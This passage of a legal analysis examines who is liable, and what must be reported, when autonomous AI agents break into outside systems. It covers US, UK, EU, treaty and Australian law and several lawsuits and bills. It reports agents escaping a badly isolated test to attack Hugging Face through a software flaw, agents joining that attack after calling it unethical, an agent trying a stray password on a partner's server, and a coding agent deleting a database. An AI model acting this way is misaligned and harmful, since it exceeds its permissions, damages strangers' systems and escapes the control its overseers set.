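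Cohen and colleagues also advise companies to document each decision to lower a safeguard, including the risk assessment and who approved it. This is good advice, but such a record can hurt a company as well as help it. Recklessness requires awareness of the risk, and a memo in which the company identifies the risk and then accepts weak containment is strong evidence of that awareness.

### What prosecutors have done

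President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, a month before the Hugging Face break-in. Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritize enforcing the CFAA against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization". Alston & Bird notes that the order doesn't widen the Act. Its wording also describes a person using AI for that purpose, so it adds some urgency to cases of misuse but very little to cases where nobody intended the AI to do this.

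FBI Director Kash Patel took a similarly narrow view at a congressional hearing in September, suggesting that the bureau would pursue people who create models with the intent to commit a crime. Attorney General Todd Blanche has said only that the Justice Department will investigate anyone associated with AI who violates criminal law. Tucker found no publicly announced FBI investigation as of September 24, and Mills (2026) reported on October 13 in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* that no charges had been filed.

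Former prosecutors disagree about whether to charge a company over what its AI agents do. Leonard Bailey, who led the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge as the statute exists today". Michael Zweiback, who ran a cybercrime section in Los Angeles, thinks the department has statutes it could use against a company that tests agents recklessly and causes substantial damage, and that it might decide to make an example of one. Bailey has the stronger argument on the access element, unless evidence emerges that someone watched the agent gain access and let it happen.

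### Civil claims and who bears the risk

A victim suing under the CFAA must still prove the required intent, because the right to sue depends on a violation. Cohen and colleagues mention foreseeability as a possible basis for such suits, but a foreseeable accident doesn't meet the definition of any offence in the table.

Ordinary negligence is more promising. The victim has to show that a company owed it a duty of care, fell short of it and thereby caused harm, but does not have to show intent. Kajunju's point about repetition is strong here, because since July 2026 no developer can plausibly claim that a hacking agent's escape from a badly sealed test was unforeseeable. The kind of loss is more likely to be the obstacle. American courts often refuse compensation in negligence for purely financial harm, as California's Supreme Court did in 2019 to businesses that lost trade after a huge gas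 leak. Staff hours spent investigating an intruder look rather like purely financial harm. In variant B of the constructed case, the partner would do better to check its contract with the billing company, which may well include a promise not to enter systems without a legitimate reason.

Tucker quotes Jack Nelson, the security chief at the software company Ivanti, comparing the developers to a tiger owner who left the cage unlocked. Under the traditional common law rule, though, the keeper of a wild animal is liable for the injuries it causes even if the cage was securely locked. This is *strict liability*, which requires no fault, and Ohm has urged Congress to adopt it for AI developers. LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, describes a more limited version, covering developers and deployers when an AI-related cyber incident leads to death or serious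 physical injury. None of the known intrusions by agents would meet that condition.

For now, when a company runs a capable model with its safeguards off, strangers bear much of the risk. The company faces little danger of prosecution, and the victim pays for its own clean-up unless it can win an uncertain civil case. This seems wrong, because the company decides to remove the filters, builds the isolation and can buy insurance, while the stranger may not know that a test is happening. The best objection to making the company liable is that developers and public institutes have to run models without safeguards to learn what they can do, and heavy liability might discourage the tests that reveal the danger. But a tester who expects to pay for escapes has a reason to isolate the machines properly, rather than a reason not to test.

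Outside laboratories, it is harder to say which company should pay. The billing company chose to give its agent 40,000 records, but only the developer could have trained the model not to use passwords it comes across. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) quotes Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, calling the division of responsibility between AI companies and users "unsettled". That uncertainty is awkward for the White House, because officials including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent have argued that existing liability law would work better than new rules. Anthropic has also warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question, according to *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026).

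### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on September 29. LASST alleges that OpenAI broke section 502 of California's Penal Code by knowingly and without permission accessing Hugging Face's computers or causing access to them, and that it took data and introduced a "computer contaminant" (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). It wants the court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again (Constantin, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, 2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

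LASST combines section 502 with section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, in force since January 2026. Under that section, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue in their defence that it "autonomously caused the harm". But LASST must still prove every element of its claim, including that OpenAI acted *knowingly*. OpenAI could still reply that nobody there knew about the access, because that would dispute an element of the claim rather than blame the AI's autonomy.

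LASST's allegation that OpenAI knew hundreds of its agents were running amok without proper safeguards, reported in Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, is therefore important. The warnings of May and June give it some support, but they are better evidence that OpenAI knew its agents could get onto the internet than that it knew they were in somebody else's computers. The judge may have to decide which kind of knowledge section 502 requires.

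Suing in a state court gives LASST one advantage. The Ninth Circuit held in Amazon's case that the federal and Californian claims succeed or fail together, but a federal court's reading of state law doesn't bind California's judges, who could read "causes" more broadly. But section 502 itself gives the right to sue to the owner or lessee of the affected computer. LASST is neither, so it needs another legal basis.

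The state is in a better position to sue over harm to someone else. According to Mills, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an inquiry on September 30 into incidents involving OpenAI's agents. In November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the company's objection that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI". That is a weak defence, even though models from Anthropic, Meta and Google also broke into outside systems.

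At the Senate hearing covered in Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), Ohm mentioned the Federal Trade Commission as another route. The commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. It doesn't have to prove intent to call a practice unfair, but it does have to show substantial injury to consumers. For a first violation, it can usually order a company to change its practices but not fine it.

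### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to fill the gap by amending the CFAA through their AI Agent Accountability Act. According to Mills, the bill would make operators liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss, and developers liable for failing to implement reasonable safeguards if they knew, or had reason to know, of the system's capabilities.

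The test for operators depends on what "knowingly" applies to. Under Mills's wording, it seems enough for the operator to know it is running the agent. The billing company knew that, so in variant B it could be liable for what happened on the partner's server. A Taiwanese summary of wire reports, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), instead describes the test as requiring the operator to know that its agent will recklessly cause the damage. Under that version, the billing company would not be liable because it suspected nothing, and most of the present gap would remain.

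"Recklessly" is also odd because it describes the agent. Recklessness means seeing a risk and ignoring it, so a court has to either decide whether the agent saw the risk or judge its conduct by an outside standard.

The bill's test for developers is stricter than Hawley's description of it. According to Roll Call, he announced liability for "reckless design", but the test's phrase "reason to know" is the language of negligence. That wording would excuse few developers, since all the leading ones know that their models can hack. Nearly every case would be a dispute over whether the safeguards were reasonable.

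Liability under both tests is criminal and civil. 葉 adds that the US Attorney General and state attorneys general could prosecute operators and developers for committing, attempting or conspiring to commit the CFAA's hacking offences. Murphy has said executives might face prison.

The bill probably doesn't cover most acts within an agent's permissions. It targets hacking, and if hacking means what the CFAA already forbids, *Van Buren* still protects someone who reads records they can open with their login. In variant A, the billing company would stay outside the Act, even though its response costs would count as loss. It is less certain whether the bill would cover deletion, because the CFAA's offence of intentional damage doesn't depend on access. If Congress replaced intent with recklessness in that offence, the operator or developer of an agent that wiped a customer's database during a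 freeze might fall within the Act.

Hawley "announced" the legislation in an October 1 press release carried by Targeted News Service, and LaCasse wrote the next day of plans to introduce it. Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that the senators had already introduced it.

Most of Hawley's Republican colleagues at the hearing were reluctant to regulate. Rick Scott and Joni Ernst worried about falling behind China. Bailey thought that rewriting a computer crime law around AI agents might not help, because these laws are supposed to be "technology neutral". A law could meet that objection by holding liable anyone who recklessly releases software of any kind that breaks into other people's computers. *Morris* shows that the problem is older than language models.

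A developer that publishes its model's weights has a different objection, that anyone can remove the safeguards afterwards. A court would have to decide whether safeguards that a stranger can remove were ever reasonable. Patel has expressed a related worry, that people shouldn't be punished for something they made lawfully and a criminal later altered.

Other bills would not change criminal law. Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin's AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products so that people could bring product liability claims (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, Semafor, 2026). Third parties most need help here, since Hugging Face was not OpenAI's customer in the test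 that went wrong.

### Agents without intentions

Legal scholars had been working for some time before these incidents on how to assign liability when an AI program lacks the mental state the law requires. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that liability should not depend on intentions that AI programs don't have, because companies could then escape liability by using such programs. They would hold the programs to objective standards instead. A court might presume that an agent intended the foreseeable consequences of its actions, or might require reasonable care. In either case, the people and organisations that deploy the agent would be responsible.

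This would give "recklessly" a workable meaning in the Hawley and Murphy bill. A court would compare the billing agent with a reasonable person doing the same job, who would know not to try a stray password on another company's server. That seems a fair basis for compensation but an uncomfortable one for prison, since an executive could be convicted based on a state of mind that a court had made up for a machine. Given the rule of lenity, Congress would at least have to choose such a standard openly.

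*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors, proposes preventing harm by having developers design agents that refuse to break a core set of laws, even when the person in charge tells them to. Under this proposal, the law would impose duties on agents directly, without giving them any rights. The main concern is "AI henchmen", agents so obedient that a user could have crimes committed without a human accomplice who might object.

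An agent built this way would have left the partner's server alone, and nobody would need to find someone to hold responsible. Building such an agent is harder than it sounds, for two reasons. First, an agent can recognise a rule and still break it, as many of OpenAI's agents did when they joined the attack on Hugging Face after calling it unethical. Second, the rules are unclear. Even Supreme Court justices disagreed about what it means to exceed authorized access, and an agent can hardly be expected to do better while handling a billing ticket.

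One proposal is to convict the AI itself. In a 2010 article on the criminal liability of artificial intelligence entities, Gabriel Hallevy described three models. Under the first, innocent agency, a human who uses the machine to commit an offence is liable. Under the second, programmers or users are liable for offences that were a natural and probable consequence of their conduct, an approach similar to what Congress is now considering. Under the third, the AI is liable if it performs the forbidden act with the required mental state, which Hallevy thought a machine could have in the legal sense. He also proposed equivalent punishments, with deletion in place of execution and a period out of service in place of prison.

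Alston & Bird reports that OpenAI has since decommissioned the research model involved in the Hugging Face attack, which is similar to the first of those penalties. OpenAI did this without a court order. It was a sensible precaution, but it did not cover any of Hugging Face's costs, and it is hard to see what a conviction would have added.

In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch take the idea of convicting an AI more seriously than most critics do. They point out that the law already punishes corporations, which have no minds either, and that convicting an AI might express society's condemnation and give its owners a reason to be careful. They still reject the idea, because punishing a machine stretches the meaning of punishment and could let the people responsible off lightly, and because more modest changes to criminal and civil law would achieve most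 of the benefit. They consider requiring a named person to supervise each AI system and answer for it. Under that rule, someone at the billing company would have had to accept responsibility for the agent before it got its login, and would have had good reason to ask why it needed all 40,000 records.

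## Applying computer misuse law in the United Kingdom, Europe and under treaties

Amazon lost its injunction against Perplexity because the Ninth Circuit thought the shopper, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. That argument would be very weak in Britain, where the main hacking offence doesn't require the defendant to access anything. It is enough to make a computer do something with the intention of accessing data. British, European and Australian laws also differ from the CFAA on whether misusing a valid login can be a crime. But an AI agent can't be convicted under any of these laws, which all require a person or company with a guilty state of mind.

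### What the British Act requires of a person

Section 1 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* applies to a person who "causes a computer to perform any function" with intent to secure access to a program or data. The access must be unauthorised, and the person must know this at the time. The person doesn't have to succeed or have a particular computer or file in mind, so someone who sends an agent to break into whatever it can find is as guilty as someone who picks a target. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

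In British statutes, "person" includes a company but not software. An operator that starts an agent has plainly caused a computer to perform a function. Perplexity also does this each time its server picks the shopping agent's next step, whichever machine then contacts Amazon. A British court would have to decide whether Perplexity intended access that it knew was unauthorised. Whether access is unauthorised depends on who can consent to it. Under section 17, access is unauthorised if the person isn't entitled to control it and lacks consent "from any person who is so entitled". If shoppers are entitled to let others see their own order histories, their consent may be enough even though Amazon objects.

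Section 3 covers any unauthorised act in relation to a computer by someone who knows the act is unauthorised and intends to impair the computer's operation, block access to data or make data unreliable. Recklessness about those effects is enough. The maximum sentence is ten years. Section 3ZA, added in 2015, covers acts that cause or risk serious damage to human welfare, the environment, a country's economy or its national security, and the worst cases carry life imprisonment.

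Recklessness in sections 3 and 3ZA applies only to the consequences, as it does in the American offence of reckless damage. Someone must still know that the act is unauthorised. The British offences are wider in one respect, because they require an act, whereas the American one requires access, and causing an act counts as doing it. A prosecutor could argue that OpenAI caused its agents' acts at Hugging Face by running them on badly isolated machines. In Empress Car, a 1998 pollution case, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that a company had caused diesel to enter a river even though an unknown person had opened the tap on its tank. The Lords later said that the ruling laid down no general rule about causation in criminal law, so it would help the prosecutor only modestly on causation, and it would not help prove knowledge, which is again the missing element.

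A person may become criminally liable after discovering what an agent has done. In *R v Miller* (1983), a man fell asleep with a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smouldering, and moved to another room. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson because he had created the danger and did nothing once he knew about it. By analogy, an engineer at the billing company who discovers the agent inside the partner's server and leaves it there might be guilty of an offence under the 1990 Act. The analogy is fairly close, though no court seems to have applied *Miller* to an AI agent.

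Developers might worry more about section 3A. It punishes anyone who supplies an "article", which can be a program, believing that it is likely to be used to commit an offence under section 1, 3 or 3ZA. A developer that sold a model to a known criminal gang could be liable, but one that merely expects its model to access other people's systems without authorisation probably isn't. The section 3A offence depends on somebody committing one of the other offences, and an agent that breaks in by itself commits none of them because it isn't a person.

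The Act applies if the defendant or the target computer was in the UK. If the staff ran AISI's exercise from the UK, the Act could therefore cover it even where the people affected were abroad. But the staff apparently didn't know about the unsanctioned actions until shortly before they shut the exercise down.

### Bignell and Allison

British courts in two 1990s cases disagreed on whether people can commit the section 1 offence using a working login. In the first, DPP v Bignell, which closely resembles *Van Buren*, two London Metropolitan Police officers had computer operators look up the registration and ownership of two cars on the Police National Computer for private purposes. O'Hanlon (1997), in *Access to police computer was authorised*, reports that the prosecution relied on the police commissioner's rule limiting access to police work. The Divisional Court, part of the High Court,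 ruled for the officers. It held that they were entitled to access the data, even for an unauthorised purpose, and that the Act was meant mainly to protect computer systems rather than the information in them. The judges saw no gap in the law, because the officers could have faced internal discipline or charges under data protection law.

Two years later, the House of Lords rejected that reasoning in a credit card fraud case. A credit analyst at American Express in Florida was authorised to open the records of customers who owed money, but her login also gave her access to accounts she had no instructions to work on. She looked at some of those and passed the details to accomplices, who forged cards and took large sums. The United States wanted Britain to extradite an alleged conspirator named Allison, so the Lords had to decide whether the analyst's conduct would have been an offence under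 the 1990 Act.

They held that it would. SCL's *RE Allison; v Bow Street Magistrates' Court, Ex Parte Allison* (1999) summarises the ruling as saying that authority to open one piece of data is not authority to open other data "of the same kind". Lord Hobhouse, who gave the leading speech, added that to "control" access means to authorise or forbid it, and that being physically able to operate the computer isn't enough. The authority must cover both the actual data and the kind of access. An employee allowed to read a file may have no authority to copy or delete it.

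That is very close to the grantor reading of authorization, which depends on approval rather than the technical setting. The High Court applied it to unusual facts in *Szilard Bellencs v Hungary* (2023). A man had copied copyrighted programs onto his laptop, and his lawyer argued that he was entitled to control access to them because he owned the machine and could open it. Mrs Justice Heather Williams rejected the argument but still found no proven offence, partly because the evidence didn't show how he got the programs. A friend who had bought them might have been entitled to let him copy them.

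In variant A of the constructed case, the billing agent's login opened all 40,000 records, much as the analyst's login opened accounts outside her work. If the company had told the agent to open only the records that a ticket required, *Allison* suggests that nobody had authorised it to open the 12,000 unrelated ones. Under *Van Buren*, the working login would probably be enough to authorise that access. A company that wrote only "resolve billing tickets" could argue that the tickets limited the agent's authority as the analyst's assignments limited hers.

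Even so, variant A probably involves no crime. Section 17 defines unauthorised access as access by a person. As under the CFAA, the company can't be that person, because it controls access to its own database. The employee who set up the agent may have lacked authority to open those records, but didn't know the agent was opening them.

*Allison* matters in practice when an employee directs the agent. Suppose a billing clerk is allowed to open only assigned accounts, but the clerk's login gives access to every record. The clerk tells an agent running under that login to find a former partner's address. The clerk has caused a computer to perform a function, intending to see a record the clerk knows they are not authorised to see. This is an offence in England but probably not under the CFAA.

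### Whether a bad purpose is enough

The law is less clear when the clerk opens an assigned account out of curiosity. The clerk has authority to access that data, so on a strict reading *Allison* does not make the access unauthorised. The Lords also accepted that the result in *Bignell* could be right, though they did not accept its reasoning. The case summary *Director of Public Prosecutions v Bignell and Another* explains that the operator who ran the search had authority to answer requests that police officers made in proper form, so the operator did nothing unauthorised.

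An AI agent is often in the operator's position, since it carries out a search for somebody else. But the agent isn't a person whose authority could make the search lawful. A court would presumably have to consider the employee who gave the instruction, which makes the employee's reasons harder to ignore. In any case, British prosecutors have charged police officers under section 1 for looking up records without a policing reason, and some officers have pleaded guilty.

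Purpose mattered more explicitly in *Director of Public Prosecutions v Lennon*, a case under section 3. David Lennon, a teenager, had used a program to send his former employer about five million emails. The district judge dismissed the charge, reasoning that a company with an email server consents to receiving email. The Divisional Court disagreed in 2006. It held that this implied consent has limits and doesn't cover messages sent to disrupt the system rather than to communicate.

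Implied consent matters for agents because much of what they use is open to everyone. The owner of a wiki that any visitor can edit has presumably consented to edits. After *Lennon*, it is doubtful that this consent covers a swarm of agents using the pages as a message board, as OpenAI's did on the German wiki. A British court might therefore call the edits unauthorised even if the agents bypassed no barrier. An offence would still require a person who knew about the edits and at least ignored the risk that they would impair the site.

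### British reform

Reform of the 1990 Act is under way, but it mostly concerns human researchers and criminals. In February 2026 a House of Commons committee debated adding a clause on reforming the Act to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* records the security minister acknowledging that the Act can leave cyber security experts "feeling constrained". Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill* reports that the government then put the reform into a separate bill, announced in the King's Speech in May.

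According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), that bill would create a Cyber Crime Risk Order to control the behaviour of cyber criminals, give the police new search powers, and make it easier for security professionals to do their work. A court could conceivably use such an order to restrict what an operator does with its agents, but an order against an agent itself would be pointless.

Protection for researchers could matter to companies that test agents, because they sometimes have to examine systems they don't own. At present they depend partly on prosecutors' discretion, and a company whose agent accidentally got into a stranger's server would want firmer protection. One researcher told The Record that when they admitted to a senior police officer that they had accessed a criminal's network, the officer told them not to worry because prosecutors would consider the public interest.

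Ministers are dealing with autonomous agents through security regulation rather than computer misuse law. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament, the minister for AI warned of serious incidents in which agents "act beyond their instructions" and announced plans for responding to them (Narayan, 2026). The statement doesn't mention the Computer Misuse Act. It proposes strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to deal with loss of control, which the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes as autonomous systems evading human oversight.

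The government tabled an amendment on AI incidents on 19 October, with detailed rules and a consultation to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Elle Smith (2026) objects that the amendment would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world. Such powers would let officials act without having to prove what anyone knew, which is the main difficulty under the 1990 Act.

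The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, published a discussion paper on AI in July 2025. The paper raised the possibility of giving some AI systems legal personality, so that they could be held liable themselves, but didn't recommend it. Legal personality would meet the requirement that the offender be a "person", but a court would still have to decide whether the system knew that its access was unauthorised.

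### The EU directive and the Budapest Convention

The technology site ITPro calls the 2015 amendments the most significant update to the British Act. They were partly meant to bring it into line with Directive 2013/40/EU, the European Union's law on attacks against information systems, which no longer binds Britain. The directive requires EU countries to have certain offences in their own law and allows them to go further, but it doesn't directly make anyone criminally liable.

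Its offence of illegal access requires a person to gain access intentionally and by "infringing a security measure". The access must also be "without right", which means that no owner, other right holder or national law allowed it. Countries may leave out minor cases.

Variant A doesn't meet the requirement that a security measure be infringed, since the billing agent's own login opened every record it read. In variant B, the agent got past the partner's password check with a password that nobody had given it. That very likely infringes a security measure, even though the password worked. The directive's introductory recitals go further in the same direction as *Van Buren*. They say that breaking a user policy or terms of service, or using an employer's system for private purposes, shouldn't lead to criminal liability if that is the only reason for calling the access unauthorised.

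Some countries have gone beyond this minimum. French law also punishes people who fraudulently *remain* in a system. A blogger known as Bluetouff used a search engine to find thousands of documents that a fault had left exposed at a French health agency. The courts acquitted him of illegal entry but convicted him of remaining, because he had found a login page, realised that the area was meant to be closed, and carried on downloading. France's highest court upheld the conviction in 2015. Claude Opus 4.7 did something similar in Anthropic's tests when it recognised that the system it had entered was real, but this did not make it stop. The French offence fits that conduct well, but again only a person can commit it.

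The directive requires countries to punish intentional deletion or alteration of data without right, in cases that aren't minor, even if no one got past a security measure. An employee who used a valid login to have an agent wipe the company's database could therefore be guilty.

Recklessness isn't enough under the directive, but "intentionally" can cover more in Europe than an American lawyer would expect. German law, for example, recognises *conditional intent*, where people see that a result is possible and accept it. An engineer who wrote that the agents would probably get into somebody's server, and that this was acceptable, might have conditional intent. An engineer who sincerely trusted the isolation to hold would not, even if that trust was foolish. Conditional intent covers some cases that the CFAA's access element leaves open, though a prosecutor would need unusually explicit evidence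 of what the engineer was thinking.

The directive's rule on companies would not make the billing company liable for what its agent did. Under that rule, a company must be liable if poor supervision by someone in a leading position has allowed "a person under its authority" to commit one of the offences for the company's benefit. The billing company supervised its agent poorly, but the agent isn't a person and committed no offence. The rule would apply if an employee had deliberately used the agent to enter the partner's server and managers had never checked what that employee was doing. To cover agents, legislators would have to change "person" and also drop the need for a completed offence, because an offence requires intent.

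The Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, known as the Budapest Convention, opened for signature in 2001, and around 80 countries have joined, including the United States, Britain and Australia. Its offence of illegal access, like the directive's, requires intent and access without right, but each country may choose whether to require that the offender also infringed a security measure or had a dishonest aim. The convention's explanatory report leaves the exact meaning of "intentionally" to national law. For a company to be liable for poor supervision, the convention requires, even more explicitly than the directive, that the offender under the company's authority be a "natural person", meaning a human being.

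### The UN convention

The United Nations Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, follows the Budapest offences quite closely. Under both treaties, illegal access must be intentional and without right, and countries may also require a breached security measure or a dishonest aim. The UN convention requires countries to make companies liable for taking part in the offences but, unlike the Budapest Convention, does not require liability for offences that result from poor supervision.

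About 70 countries signed the UN Convention against Cybercrime after it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. It comes into force 90 days after the fortieth country ratifies it. Hardly any had ratified it by the end of 2025, so it is probably not in force yet. Once in force, it would bind governments, not operators, and would affect operators mainly through changes in national law or foreign police requests for their logs.

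### Australia

An AI agent's intrusion has most directly become a government matter in Australia. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Faces Another 'Rogue' Agent Incident* (2026) reports that a task force is investigating the agent's access to the Medicare statistics portal, including what data it reached and whether it affected other systems. The investigation is official action, but it is far from a prosecution.

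The most relevant offence is section 478.1 of Australia's federal Criminal Code. It applies to a person who intentionally causes unauthorised access to restricted data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. Data is restricted if an access control system protects it. The Jakarta Post's *Australia says OpenAI agent hacked into government website* (2026) reports that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. Only access to the non-public files could fall under this offence.

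Under the Code, a person causes access if their conduct "substantially contributes" to it, so OpenAI could hardly argue that its agent, and not the company, caused the access. Access also isn't unauthorised merely because someone has an "ulterior purpose", which puts into the statute much of what the US Supreme Court had to work out in *Van Buren*. A case against OpenAI would therefore depend on the blocks the agent bypassed and whether anyone intended it to bypass them.

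Australian law also lets prosecutors prove a company's state of mind by showing that its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated breaking the law, or that the company failed to maintain a culture requiring compliance. Evidence that the company explained away repeated warnings would help show this. The Code also attributes to a company the conduct of any "employee, agent or officer" acting within their role. In law an agent is a person who acts for someone else, so the phrase would not include an AI agent.

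| Law | Must the actor be a person? | Can purpose make access unauthorised? | Does recklessness suffice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, CFAA | Yes, or a company | Generally not, after *Van Buren* | Only about damage, and the access must be intentional |
| United Kingdom, 1990 Act | Yes, or a company | Unsettled, though a limit on which data someone may open does count | Only about impairment or serious damage, and the person must know the act is unauthorised |
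| EU, Directive 2013/40/EU | Yes, with companies liable through people | Not if a breach of workplace or user policy is the only ground | No, but national law may go further |
| Budapest Convention | Yes, with companies liable through people | Left to each country | No, but each country defines intent |
| UN convention, probably not yet in force | Yes, with companies liable for taking part | Left to each country | No |
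| Australia, Criminal Code | Yes, or a company | Not by itself | Only about impairment, and the person must know the act is unauthorised |

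## Deciding whether the event must be reported

Hacking laws require a person who meant to break in, but many reporting duties do not. A company may have to notify a regulator of an event within days, even if no one could be prosecuted for it and the company does not yet know why its agent acted. An incident team should therefore check its reporting duties early, while intent and authorization are still in dispute.

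Reporting duties depend on how each law defines the event. Some definitions concern only what happened to data or to a service. Others require unauthorized or malicious activity. A few recent laws, written for AI developers, describe the model's own behaviour.

### Rules that depend on the result

Under Article 4 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, a personal data breach is a "breach of security" that leads to the "accidental or unlawful" destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to "unauthorised disclosure of, or access to" that data. The definition doesn't mention an attacker, and the word "accidental" means that a breach doesn't require intent.

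The organisation that decides why and how to use the data, called the *controller*, must notify its data protection authority unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk is high, the controller must also tell the people affected.

Suppose the billing company in the constructed case has customers in the EU. In variant A, its agent emailed 300 of their records to an outside body, a disclosure the company never approved. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, accepts that human staff can cause a breach of *security* even when every control worked as configured. Its 2021 guidelines with examples of breaches describe an employee who copies client contacts from a database during a notice period. The employee had access to the data for work, but the Board still expects the company to notify the authority. The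 billing agent's email is hard to distinguish from this example.

The agent read the other 11,700 records but didn't send them, so it is less certain that this was a breach. It was one only if the access was unauthorised, which depends on how the authority interprets authorisation. The company should describe these records in its notification anyway, since the authority will want to know the scale of the event.

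A personal data breach under the GDPR includes the destruction of data as well as its disclosure. If the GDPR had applied to the database that Replit's coding agent deleted, the loss would have been a breach even if a backup restored the records the same day. A quick recovery might make the risk low enough that the controller doesn't have to notify the authority, but it must still keep a record of what happened.

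The EU's NIS2 Directive covers larger organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health and digital infrastructure. It defines an incident as "an event compromising the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality" of data or of services that depend on computer systems. These organisations must report an incident if it is *significant*, meaning it has caused or could cause severe disruption or financial loss to the organisation, or considerable damage to others.

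NIS2 requires the early warning to state, where applicable, whether the organisation suspects an unlawful or malicious act, but the duty to report doesn't depend on the answer. An electricity company whose agent uses its own login to switch off a control system has to report the event even if the company answers "no". The Commission's detailed rules for cloud companies and some other digital providers include one test that depends on "suspectedly malicious" access, but an event can instead meet a test based on results, such as a direct loss above €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower.

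### Rules that require something unauthorized or malicious

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires companies listed on American stock exchanges to disclose material cybersecurity incidents. Its 2023 rules define an incident as an "unauthorized occurrence" on or through a company's systems that "jeopardizes the confidentiality, integrity, or availability" of those systems or the information in them.

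The SEC reads "unauthorized" broadly, so the term probably covers the billing agent's email even though the agent acted within its permissions. When it adopted the rules, the SEC explained that an accidental exposure of customer data can be an incident without any confirmed malicious activity. That is closer to the grantor reading of authorization than to the control reading. Materiality is more likely to decide whether the company must report. A company has to disclose an incident only if a reasonable investor would consider it important, and a leak of 300 records that cost $18,000 to handle usually won't meet that test unless customers start leaving because of it.

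The definition also requires that the occurrence endanger the company's own systems or information, which has an odd result when a company's agent attacks others. Google, for example, would not have to disclose Gemini's intrusions in May under this rule merely because they harmed the companies Gemini entered.

American state laws on data breaches are often stricter about access. California's law requires an "unauthorized acquisition" of computerized personal data, but makes an exception when "an employee or agent" of the business acquires the data in good faith for the business's purposes. An AI agent isn't an agent in that legal sense, though a company could argue that it should count as one. That argument wouldn't help the billing company, because the exception no longer applies once the data is further disclosed without authorization. The company would still have to check what the records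 contained, since the law covers only certain kinds of personal information, such as Social Security numbers.

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 will create a broader federal duty. It uses a general definition of an incident as something that jeopardizes information or a system "without lawful authority". CISA published a proposed rule in April 2024 and later postponed the final version to May 2026 at the earliest. The duty begins only when a final rule takes effect, so a company should check whether one has taken effect before relying on the Act's deadlines.

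CISA's proposal would cover serious effects, such as a halt in industrial operations, whatever caused them. But the event must first qualify as an incident, so Anthropic's objection to the words "lawful authority" in NIST's guidance applies here too. A water company whose agent closed the wrong valves could argue in good faith that the agent's login gave it lawful authority, so the company didn't have to report the event. That would be a poor outcome for a law meant to warn the government about failing infrastructure. CISA could prevent it by defining lawful authority as authority for the particular act.

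The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is the least suited to agents. Since September 2026, manufacturers of software and connected devices have had to report an *actively exploited vulnerability*, meaning one for which there is "reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it in a system" without the owner's permission. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents that reached Hugging Face first got out through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a commercial product for storing software packages. OpenAI owned the system and hadn't agreed to the exploit. If this happened today, Artifactory's maker would still have to decide whether agents trying to cheat on a test are a "malicious actor".

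Reporting is sensible because criminals can soon use a flaw that an agent can find and exploit, whatever the agent's motives were. The manufacturer may have to report in any case, because the Act separately requires reports of severe incidents affecting a product's security, even those that don't involve malice.

### American laws about the model's conduct

California's SB 53 applies to *frontier developers*, companies that train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025), an archived copy of the text, contains four kinds of incident:

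1. Someone accesses, changes or takes a model's weights without authorization, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring". This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

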